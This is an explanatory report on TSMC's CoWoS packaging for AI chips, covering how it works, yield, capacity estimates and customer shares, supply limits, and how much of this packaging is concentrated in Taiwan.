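# Advanced packaging capacity for AI chips: TSMC's CoWoS, its concentration in Taiwan, and US efforts to build it

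## How CoWoS joins processors and memory into one AI chip

Advanced packaging methods join several pieces of silicon in one package, with far denser wiring between them than an ordinary package or circuit board allows. Chipmakers build circuits on round silicon wafers, then cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. For decades, packaging was the cheap last step, in which a factory fixed one die to a base, connected it and sealed it. An AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs AI models, combines several dies from different manufacturers, which become a working chip only when they are packaged together.

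The most common packaging method for these chips is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and trade publisher, forecasts in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) that 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators will ship worldwide in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packaging. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, and capacity has been short since 2023.

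### Why the memory sits millimetres from the processor

Running a large AI model means multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the processor has to fetch from memory repeatedly. If the numbers arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle. AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. Each stack has 1,024 data wires in the generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, compared with 64 for a standard PC memory module.

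The bandwidth comes mostly from the number of wires. TSMC's *CoWoS®* product page lists a 2019 AI training accelerator with four HBM2 stacks and 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Spread across 4,096 wires, that is only about 2.3 gigabits per second per wire.

An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires between a processor and an HBM stack. The stack is about 11 mm wide. On a board with lines and gaps of 100 micrometres, one layer fits five wires per millimetre, or 55 across the width of the stack. The coarsest wiring that TSMC offers in CoWoS has lines and gaps of 2 micrometres, which fits 250 wires per millimetre, or 2,750 across the same width. The contacts under the die have to shrink too. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, says its rival method has roughly 50 times the connection density of traditional flip-chip packaging, in which a die sits face down on solder bumps,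 and over 200 times with silicon bridges, according to *Advanced Packaging* (2026) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. These are ASE's figures for its own product, but they give a rough idea of the difference.

Dense wiring also has to be short. A very thin wire has high resistance, so a signal weakens and blurs as it travels, and sending each bit further takes more energy. A small, simple driver circuit is enough for a few millimetres, but each of those thousands of wires would need a much stronger driver to cross several centimetres of board.

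### The process, step by step

CoWoS connects the dies through short, dense wiring in an interposer, a thin layer that lies under all of them. The name stands for "chip on wafer on substrate," which is the order of assembly. Manufacturers mount chips on a wafer of interposers, then mount each unit on a substrate, the base that connects it to the circuit board.

Processor wafers and HBM stacks arrive already tested. They usually come from different companies, according to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, so a fault in one supplier's part can ruin another's. Testing beforehand matters because a package works only if all its parts do. If a package combined two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, all untested and each with a 95% chance of being good, only about 60% of packages would work (0.95 to the tenth power). Even good tests miss some faults, such as those that appear only at full speed or full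 heat.

Meanwhile, TSMC makes the interposers. In the original version of CoWoS, these are silicon, with layers of copper wiring on top and vertical copper connections, called through-silicon vias, running through the silicon. A wire may have a break or a via may have a void, but no dies are attached yet, so TSMC can leave the bad site out without losing any. TSMC (2021) classes CoWoS as a "chip last" process because the wiring is made before the dies are attached. In InFO, the company's other main packaging family, the dies go in first, so a later wiring fault means losing them too.

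Next, machines place the dies face down on the interposer wafer and attach them to it with microbumps, solder contacts a few tens of micrometres apart. A slightly misplaced or bent die can leave some bumps unconnected, and excess solder can short neighbouring bumps. Liquid resin then fills the gaps under the dies, and a moulding compound surrounds them. The resin can trap air bubbles, and it shrinks more than silicon as it cools, which can warp the wafer or crack a joint. Once the resin hardens, replacing a bad die is no longer practical.

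WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes the remaining steps. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vias, adds larger solder bumps there, and cuts the wafer into units. Grinding and sawing can both chip or crack the silicon. Each unit is then mounted on a substrate and given a final test. The substrate is mostly resin and expands several times as much as silicon when heated, so the package bends. Larger packages bend more, and the outermost joints take the most strain.

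The value at risk rises with each assembly step. A bad interposer can be discarded on its own, but a cracked joint on the substrate means scrapping the interposer, the substrate, every processor die and every HBM stack, even though nearly all of those parts were good.

TSMC reports that this now happens rarely. In May 2026, its vice president Yuan Li-pen put the yield (the share of units that work) at more than 98% for its largest CoWoS packages in production (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, another vice president, Jun He, said yields were consistently above 98% and as high as 99% for some products (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*). Neither account specifies which steps these company figures cover.

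For a ten-part package to reach a 98% yield, each part must be attached successfully 99.8% of the time, assuming failures are independent. At the same success rate per part, a thirty-part package would have a 94% yield. TSMC plans packages of about that size for 2028, and each one it scraps will contain about three times as many good parts as a scrapped ten-part package.

### Three kinds of interposer

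TSMC sells three variants of CoWoS, which differ in what the interposer is made of. The materials and dates below are from TSMC. Most of the information about which chips use each variant is from TrendForce research of September 2026, which 蘇 (2026) reports at length in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*.

| Variant | Interposer | Volume production since | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One large piece of silicon | 2012 | Most earlier AI server chips; Microsoft's Maia 200 |
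| CoWoS-R | Polymer with copper wiring | 2023 | TSMC's page names none |
| CoWoS-L | Moulded layer with copper wiring and small silicon bridges inside it | 2024 | Current Nvidia and AMD accelerators; Meta's MTIA 400 |

Silicon allows the finest wiring, with lines less than a micrometre wide, but a large, thin sheet of it is hard to make. According to TrendForce, CoWoS-S can hold two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and chips that need more have to use another variant. The polymer in CoWoS-R has coarser wiring, but it bends a little, so it absorbs some of the strain between die and substrate and can be made larger.

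CoWoS-L is a compromise between the two. It uses small silicon bridges only where two dies meet and need thousands of connections, and copper in a moulded layer for power and everything else. TSMC can reuse one bridge design in several products. The interposer can also hold capacitors directly under the processor to steady its power supply.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation drove the shift to CoWoS-L starting in 2025, according to a TrendForce release on I-Connect007. DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that CoWoS-L's share would reach 75% by the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce now expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt it in 2027. It also expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream packaging for AI chips through 2028 because it is more mature than Intel's competing method and has a better yield, 蘇 reports.

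### The reticle limit and the growth of the interposer

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto the wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), and this reticle limit caps the size of a single die. A larger processor has to be split across several dies, which is much of the reason for advanced packaging. An interposer can exceed the limit because its wiring is simple enough for TSMC to join neighbouring exposures into one pattern. The industry gives interposer sizes in multiples of the reticle limit.

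Interposers have grown quickly. TSMC's timeline lists a GPU on a one-reticle interposer in 2019 and, with the chip designer Broadcom, the first two-reticle interposer in 2020. CoWoS-S reaches a maximum of 3.3 reticles. The first CoWoS-L product, in 2024, measured 3.5 reticles, and by April 2026 TSMC was producing 5.5-reticle packages, or about 4,700 square millimetres (TSMC, 2026). In the same announcement, TSMC scheduled a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, and larger versions for 2029.

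TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that the company was mass-producing packages of 5 reticles (presumably 5.5, rounded) and developing versions of 9 and 14, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. TSMC already had plans for the middle size in April 2025, when it intended to start volume production in 2027 of a 9.5-reticle version with up to 12 HBM stacks, as Converge Digest reported.

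### Large rectangles on a round wafer

TSMC makes interposers on round wafers 300 mm across, and large rectangles don't fill a circle well. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles is about 69 mm on a side. Not counting margins and saw cuts, a three-by-three grid of them fits on a wafer and covers 60% of it, and the rest is wasted.

Interposers the size of 14 reticles fit worse on a 300 mm wafer. Four have a combined area of about 48,000 square millimetres, but the largest rectangle that fits inside the wafer has an area of 45,000, so they cannot be arranged two by two, whatever their proportions. A wafer that once carried dozens of interposers would carry three, in staggered rows, so a wafer count is a poor guide to the number of chips unless the interposer size is known.

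TSMC's answer is CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel, a change that Chen (2026) calls "round-to-square" in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*. TSMC has chosen 310 by 310 mm panels, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026). Such a panel has only 36% more area than a wafer, but it holds 16 of the 69 mm squares instead of nine. It would hold six 14-reticle interposers of 100 by 120 mm, twice as many as the wafer. On the October call, Wei presented CoPoS as a way to control future costs.

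Panel-level packaging is not in production yet. Suppliers still have to prove new equipment and materials for square panels, and TrendForce lists warping among the main bottlenecks. In a June release, TrendForce projected pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. It expects Nvidia's Feynman platform to use the method first.

### Intel's alternative

The main technical rival to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB, which has no full-size interposer. Intel instead embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet, and runs the remaining connections through the substrate itself. This saves an expensive part, but the bridges have limited room for wiring. According to TrendForce research on DRAMeXchange, EMIB has lower bandwidth and slightly longer delays than CoWoS, which makes it more attractive to companies that design their own AI chips than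 to GPU makers. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages and expects Google to use it. Intel gives its current size as more than 6 reticles, but this is the total area of the system, since there is no interposer to measure. Yield is the weak point for now. TrendForce lists better yield among the design's advantages, but Chang and Chao cite reports of about 90% for EMIB-T, which would mean five times as much scrap as at 98%. In *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* on SemiWiki, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo argues that Google cares a great deal about this eight-point difference because low cost is its edge over Nvidia.

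### From niche product to scarce one

TSMC began volume production of CoWoS in 2012, before the AI boom, with programmable chips for Xilinx that used the interposer to build one very large chip out of several smaller dies. For some years, few products could justify the cost. Former TSMC executive Shin-Puu Jeng described in an interview how the company turned a niche laboratory concept into an industry standard (Ho, 2026, *Behind CoWoS (part 2)*).

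TSMC's timeline lists Nvidia's GP100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, in 2016, and its successor, GV100, in 2017, alongside a supercomputer processor from NEC. Fujitsu's A64FX followed in 2018. By August 2019, customers had more than 60 CoWoS designs in production or development. The technology was established by then, but it was still used for supercomputers, network equipment and other expensive, low-volume machines. Demand for AI accelerators jumped after generative AI took off in late 2022, and nearly all of them needed CoWoS. TrendForce describes CoWoS supply as structurally tight from 2023 on.

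## How much CoWoS capacity exists and how it limits AI chip supply

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Almost every figure is an estimate by analysts or the trade press, who often cite unnamed investors and suppliers. The figures are in 300 mm interposer wafers per month and are usually for the rate TSMC reaches by the end of the year.

The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry site SemiWiki from around the end of 2024. The source for 2026 is TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which cites the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News. The source for 2027 is Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which reports what it calls "market chatter". The 2028 figure is the least well supported because it comes from AsiaAI.FYI's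 *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

| Year-end | Wafers per month | Covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | TSMC | Estimate | Nenni, about December 2024 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | TSMC | Estimate | Nenni, about December 2024 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | TSMC | Forecast when published | Nenni, about December 2024 |
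| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TSMC | Forecast | TrendForce, June 2026 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | TSMC | Forecast | Chen, July 2026 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | TSMC | Forecast | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 |

Nenni calls the series "total" CoWoS capacity, but the post is about TSMC, and other analysts treat the numbers as TSMC's alone. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE and Amkor, do similar work. The newspaper expected them to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month in 2026, bringing the industry close to 200,000. This total is easy to confuse with the same figure for TSMC alone in 2027.

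Forecasts of CoWoS capacity in 2026 rose by more than half in two years. In August 2024, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* forecast 70,000–80,000 wafers for 2026. A few months later, Nenni's post forecast 90,000–110,000, and by September 2026 AsiaAI.FYI put the year-end figure at about 130,000. Chen and Shen's forecast for 2025 was close, but they expected growth to slow sharply after that, and capacity nearly doubled instead. In June 2025, DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, partly because US export restrictions would cut sales to China, but the shortage continued.

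### Checking the estimates against each other

TSMC has given one public figure that can be used to check these estimates. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by about 19 (1.8 to the fifth power). If TSMC ends 2027 at 200,000 wafers per month, it had at most about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the 13,000–16,000 estimated for 2023. This is a weak check, because ending 2027 at 150,000 would imply at most about 7,900 in 2022, which is also plausible.

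TrendForce separately expects TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. An increase of that size from 130,000 would bring capacity to more than 208,000, in line with Chen's figure.

Annual totals are harder to reconcile. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages 100,000 a month, or 1.2 million for the year. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 1.3 million wafers for 2026, but 28% of that was "CoWoS-like" capacity, the industry's term for similar packaging at other companies. The rest is about 940,000 wafers, or 78,000 a month, so the forecast does not confirm the 1.2 million estimate. The gap is not surprising, because the forecast predates most of the upward revisions.

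A reported order by Nvidia better supports the higher total of 1.2 million wafers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026. That would be about 70% of the higher total but nearly 90% of the lower one, 940,000, and the lower total would leave very little for Google, AMD and Amazon. Either TSMC's capacity is closer to the higher total, or Nvidia booked some of those wafers with other companies.

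### From wafers to chips

The number of finished packages is the number of wafers, times the packages that fit on each wafer, times the yield. TSMC's reported yields are about 98%, so yield losses reduce output only slightly. The number of packages per wafer has a much larger effect, because interposers keep growing and so fewer fit on each wafer.

A 300 mm wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres. By area alone, it holds at most about 25 interposers of 3.3 reticles or 16 of 5 reticles. TSMC needs 56% more wafers to make the same number of packages with the larger interposers. Gaps between interposers and the unusable edge of the wafer make the true counts lower.

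Nvidia's packages have also grown, so fewer fit on a wafer. The H100, its main AI chip in 2023, has a processor die of 814 square millimetres and six HBM stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. At 11 by 11 mm per stack, the silicon totals about 1,540 square millimetres, so a wafer could hold no more than 45 packages. The newer Blackwell B200 has two processor dies and eight stacks. If each die is close to the reticle limit, the total is nearly 2,700 square millimetres, and the maximum falls to about 26 packages.

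A wafer yields over 40% fewer packages with the B200, but each B200 contains two processor dies, so the wafer carries 52 large dies instead of 45. Growth in wafers therefore overstates growth in packages much more than it does growth in computing power.

The 2027 forecasts allow another rough check. DIGITIMES's shipment forecast implies that TSMC will package about 22 million accelerators that year. If TSMC's capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers per month during the year, it can process about 2 million wafers. That is about 11 accelerators per wafer, which is plausible for large interposers. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because network chips and server processors use some of the CoWoS wafers.

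### Who gets the capacity

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has the most detailed public estimates of customers' shares of CoWoS capacity. According to its *Methodology*, it uses chip sales to estimate how many chips each company made, then converts those into wafers using interposer size and yield. It assumes that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship. For total supply, it draws a straight line between year-end estimates, including Nenni's. An error in those estimates would change every customer's share but not the estimated number of wafers each one used.

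Nenni's post also has a forecast of 2025 demand by customer, which agrees fairly well with Epoch's results.

| Customer | Epoch AI, 2025 | Nenni, forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 wafers (58.5%) | 63% |
| Google | 81,000 wafers (about 13%) | 13%, listed under Broadcom |
| AMD | 55,000 wafers (8.6%) | 8% |
| Amazon | About 7% (the remainder of the four-company total) | 3% with its design partner Alchip, plus any share of Marvell's 8% |

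Google and Broadcom appear together because Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and orders much of their production. Adding the two would count the same wafers twice. JP Morgan, whose figures Epoch uses as a cross-check, gives a higher estimate for Broadcom of 96,000 wafers in 2025, but some of those may be for other Broadcom customers, such as Meta.

Epoch AI estimates that these four companies used 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but its shorter analysis puts their share at over 90%. Much of the difference comes from the total supply assumed. The shorter analysis uses a year that starts and ends eight weeks earlier, when capacity was smaller, and gets a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Nvidia's share and wafer count in the table imply a total of about 644,000.

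Nvidia's share rose from 53.4% in 2024. If the reported figure for its 2026 booking is right, its wafers will more than double in a year, but TrendForce expects its shipments of high-end GPUs to rise only about 30%, 蘇 reports. Larger packages explain part of the gap. Nvidia may also be booking more than it will use, building stock or packaging other products, and any of the three estimates could be wrong.

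Some capacity also went into chips that Nvidia could not sell promptly. Epoch estimates that US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a version made for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year, which it probably meant for Chinese buyers. Both chips have much the same layout as the H100, so no more than 45 fit on a wafer, and together they used at least 29,000 wafers. Nvidia, as quoted by Epoch, said its inventory was growing because it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components".

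### Whether packaging is the limit

In 2023, packaging was among the clearest limits on AI chip supply. That year, SemiAnalysis wrote that the H100 would stay sold out into early 2024, even as Nvidia was increasing shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter.

Epoch's quarterly estimates suggest that pressure on CoWoS capacity peaked around the end of 2024. The four companies used 98% of it in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. But their share of the world's HBM, by value, rose from about two-thirds throughout 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

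These quarterly figures depend on when Epoch assumes each chip was packaged, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats the annual totals as more reliable. Other companies also use CoWoS, so an 84% share doesn't mean that 16% of the lines were idle. A total can also hide a mismatch between variants. Epoch cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply.

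Epoch estimates that the same four companies used only about 10% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2025, which left a large supply used for phone and computer chips that AI could draw on. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that this supply is running out. All the main AI accelerators are moving to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026. They expect AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output that year and 86% in 2027, and the production lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided that memory and packaging were available.

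They consider memory the next limit. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising. Ordinary memory has also become so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch production to HBM. CoWoS was "tight but easing", partly because other companies could do some of the packaging. Nvidia, for example, had turned to Amkor to package H200s for China.

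Four months later, TSMC's Wei again described packaging as a main constraint. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked about competition from Intel's EMIB-T. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more processor wafers, which are most of its business. That reasoning holds only if at least some customers could get more wafers but not the packaging for them.

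A month earlier, Economic Daily News had reported that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. This is compatible with what Wei said, because a 10% gap is still a shortage. The newspaper cited institutional investors and did not explain how they measured demand.

SemiAnalysis's view is harder to reconcile with Wei's, but it helps that, according to SemiAnalysis, TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around its supply of 3 nm wafers, since packaging lines are useless without dies to package. TSMC's public figures are consistent with this. It expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, and four years of 80% annual growth in CoWoS amount to a 10.5-fold increase. Because wafer supply and packaging capacity are so closely matched, a small delay in either can determine which runs out first, and this can differ between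 customers.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity, though Amazon had recently gained 3 nm wafers. TrendForce had found similar shortages in the spring, and SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) reports that they had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and raw materials.

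In November, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full. TSMC was serving AI accelerators first, so orders for server processors were moving to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. Because less urgent packaging work can go to other firms, a packaging shortage is easier to relieve than a shortage of 3 nm wafers, where TSMC has a clear technical lead over its only competitors, Intel and Samsung. Adding CoWoS capacity alone would raise chip output only until wafers or HBM ran out, and both are so tight that this limit is probably close.

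Higher CoWoS prices are unlikely to reduce demand much. TSMC is considering raising them by up to 20%, according to supply chain reports in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The company has not confirmed this. Epoch estimates that the four big customers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, including $8.3 billion on CoWoS. A 20% increase in CoWoS prices would have raised the total by about 3%.

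### Why expansion takes time

TSMC needs a building before it can install packaging equipment, and converting an existing one takes time. In August 2024, Chen and Shen reported that the company had just bought a display-panel factory. Nenni expected small-scale production there only by the end of 2025. The factory had room to process 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, more than TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the time, but TSMC planned to use some of it for other packaging methods. By July 2026, crews were working around the clock on almost all of the company's new plants, suppliers told DIGITIMES (*傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢*, 2026).

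The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Chen reports that TSMC told suppliers early in 2026 to expect much larger orders for 2027 but had not yet divided those orders among them by July, and that some suppliers feared late deliveries. A machine ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the July call that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans.

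TSMC also chooses not to build all the capacity its customers ask for. Wei said on the same call that each customer's forecast might be honest, yet "all the truth together is not a truth". Chip companies compete for many of the same data centre projects, and if each one plans to win, their combined forecasts exceed what the market can buy. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and talks to the cloud companies that buy the chips. It also checks on their data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure the chips will not end up in storage.

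Misjudging demand would be expensive for TSMC, which in July raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Between 10% and 20% of that, or roughly $6–13 billion, is for advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. When an analyst asked whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no guarantee, but said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

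## How much of the world's advanced packaging is in Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip packaging range from 28% to about 90%. They differ in whether they cover all chips or only AI chips, and in whether they count plants in Taiwan or Taiwanese companies' plants anywhere in the world.

*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives two figures for packaging and testing as a whole, one from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and one from ITRI, a research institute backed by Taiwan's government. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore. The best-defined estimate for AI chips is from DIGITIMES. Its analyst Tony Huang discussed the estimate with Chen in *Advanced packaging emerges as AI's next performance frontier* (November 2025). The CoWoS rows below use capacity forecasts by DIGITIMES and TrendForce, and an October 2025 I-Connect007 article about TSMC's plants.

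| What the figure covers | Taiwan's share | Year | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip assembly, packaging and testing | 28% | 2022 | Capacity, by plant location | BCG, in Tung |
| Packaging and testing by OSATs | 49.0% | 2024 | Output value of Taiwan's industry | ITRI, in Tung |
| All advanced packaging | No reliable figure | – | – | – |
| Packaging of data-centre AI chips | 77% | 2024 | Market share, by company nationality | Chen, November 2025 |
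| The same, without HBM assembly | 90% | 2024 | Market share, by company nationality | Chen, November 2025 |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | At least about 70% | 2026 (forecast) | Capacity, by plant location | Calculated from DIGITIMES and TrendForce |
| TSMC's CoWoS alone | 100% | 2025 | Plant location | I-Connect007 |

The first two rows differ because ITRI and BCG measure different things, and the gap is wider when the years match, since ITRI's figure for 2022 was 53.9%. ITRI measures mainly the OSATs' business. It largely leaves out packaging that foundries and other chipmakers do themselves, because they seldom publish separate revenue for it, so most of TSMC's CoWoS work is missing. BCG counts installed capacity by location and puts China, at 30%, slightly ahead of Taiwan.

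ITRI's series also shows a decline in Taiwan's share, which stayed between 55% and 58% from 2011 to 2021 and then fell every year. ITRI forecast 48.1% for 2025. Chinese firms gained much of the share Taiwan lost. In 2024 JCET, the largest of them, grew by 19% while ASE's revenue slipped. Taiwan's share of packaging as a whole fell in the same years that it came to dominate the packaging of AI chips.

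DIGITIMES's 77% is the share held by companies based in Taiwan, wherever their plants are. Huang spoke of "Taiwanese companies", and DIGITIMES's *Global Data Center AI Chip Packaging Market Forecast 2024-2030*, which gives 76%, specifies firms with headquarters in Taiwan. The distinction made little difference in 2024, because all of TSMC's packaging plants were in Taiwan. It will matter more once TSMC packages chips in Arizona, since that work will still count as Taiwanese. Huang expects the share to be near 70% in 2030, but the share of the work done in Taiwan could be well below that.

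The estimate covers server processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. It also includes the assembly of HBM stacks, which happens mostly in South Korea. If Taiwanese firms did almost none of that, the two percentages imply that HBM assembly was about 14% of the market. DIGITIMES forecasts that the market will grow about 45% a year, to $51 billion in 2030, so Taiwanese firms' revenue would rise more than eightfold even with the expected fall in their share to 70%.

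Taiwan has at least about 70% of the forecast 2026 capacity for CoWoS and similar methods, based on TSMC's share alone. TSMC's share is 72% in DIGITIMES's forecast and 67% to 74% in TrendForce's ranges. Taiwan's true share is higher because ASE and SPIL also do some of the remaining work there.

### Does TSMC do 90% of advanced packaging?

*advanced packaging is the latest ai bottleneck*, an April 2026 article on the Taiwan-based news site Domino Theory, cites an estimate that TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging for AI chips. The estimate is from Tommy Tsai of C Sun, a Taiwanese maker of packaging equipment. In September the site wrote that TSMC provides 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, without limiting the claim to AI chips or giving a source.

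Tsai's version is plausible. It is close to DIGITIMES's forecast that 85.8% of high-end accelerators shipped in 2027 will use TSMC packaging. It also matches Huang's figure of 90% for 2024, though that figure covers all Taiwanese companies and excludes HBM. Tsai may have been thinking of Huang's figure.

The broader version can't be right, at least by revenue. The research firm Yole estimates that all advanced packaging was worth $38 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Ninety percent of that is $34 billion, or 38% of TSMC's entire revenue that year. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reports that institutional investors put CoWoS at only 7% to 9% of TSMC's revenue, which is $6.3–8.1 billion, or 17% to 21% of Yole's market. TSMC's other packaging methods add to this, but not nearly enough to reach 90%. Yole's category also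 includes many cheaper packages for phones and computers, which other companies make in huge numbers.

Even the lower estimate may be too high. DIGITIMES's growth forecast implies that packaging for all data-centre AI chips was worth only about $5.4 billion in 2024, less than the investors' figure for CoWoS alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but neither is consistent with a 90% share.

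### The plants in Taiwan and elsewhere

As of December 2025, TSMC had seven numbered advanced packaging sites, all in Taiwan, according to a list in Tung. They lie along the western side of the island, within about 250 km of one another. The oldest are in Hsinchu, Tainan and Longtan, and most of the recent expansion is at the other four.

| Site | Location | Recent expansion |
|---|---|---|
| AP5 | Taichung, central Taiwan | A second building, due to open in the first half of 2025 |
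| AP6 | Zhunan, near Hsinchu | Occupancy permit for a second building in December 2024 |
| AP7 | Chiayi, in the south-west | Construction began in May 2024; more plants announced in July 2026 |
| AP8 | Tainan, in the south | Former Innolux display factory; first output due by the end of 2025 |

TSMC's Chiayi site is growing fastest, but reports of the same announcement by Taiwan's science minister differ on the number of additional plants. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reported three, and AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) reported two. The site is in Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people where, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026), one of the world's largest packaging bases is replacing sugarcane fields. In late September, *엔비디아·애플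 주문 폭주…TSMC, 첨단 패키징 공장 5개 더 짓는다* (도, 2026) reported plans for five more packaging plants, which may include those in Chiayi.

Some new sites don't add capacity. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026) describes one where TSMC will test materials and equipment.

ASE's main base is in Kaohsiung, and SPIL's is in and around Taichung. TSMC outsources parts of its packaging to ASE and Amkor, Webull reported in April 2026. C Sun's orders reflect this overflow from TSMC. The company told Domino Theory that OSATs accounted for 8% to 10% of its revenue in 2025 and will account for more than 20% in 2026. Taiwan's five largest packaging and testing firms plan to spend $14.4 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, including $10.5 billion by ASE. Some of that will go abroad. But when TSMC hands work to ASE or SPIL, the chip often moves only to another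 Taiwanese city, so outsourcing eases TSMC's capacity shortages but does little to protect supply if something happens to the island.

South Korea has the most important packaging capacity for AI chips outside Taiwan, because SK hynix and Samsung assemble most HBM there. The supply of accelerators therefore depends on both South Korea and Taiwan. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that Intel also has a packaging partnership with Amkor in Songdo, near Seoul.

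China has more ordinary packaging capacity than Taiwan by BCG's count, and China's SJ Semiconductor offers a method similar to CoWoS. Memory is a weak point for China because its main supplier, CXMT, makes HBM2E, which is three generations behind HBM4. Huang expects Chinese AI chips to account for more than 15% of world shipments by 2030 but only 10% to 12% of revenue, because they will be less advanced.

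Intel has a site in Malaysia for EMIB and for Foveros, its method of stacking dies. TVBS calls Malaysia the leading overflow location for Taiwanese firms that want to spread their political risk. Japan had about 6% of the world's assembly and testing capacity in 2022, and TSMC's plant in Kumamoto had no advanced packaging line at the end of 2025. Japan matters more as a supplier of substrates and materials.

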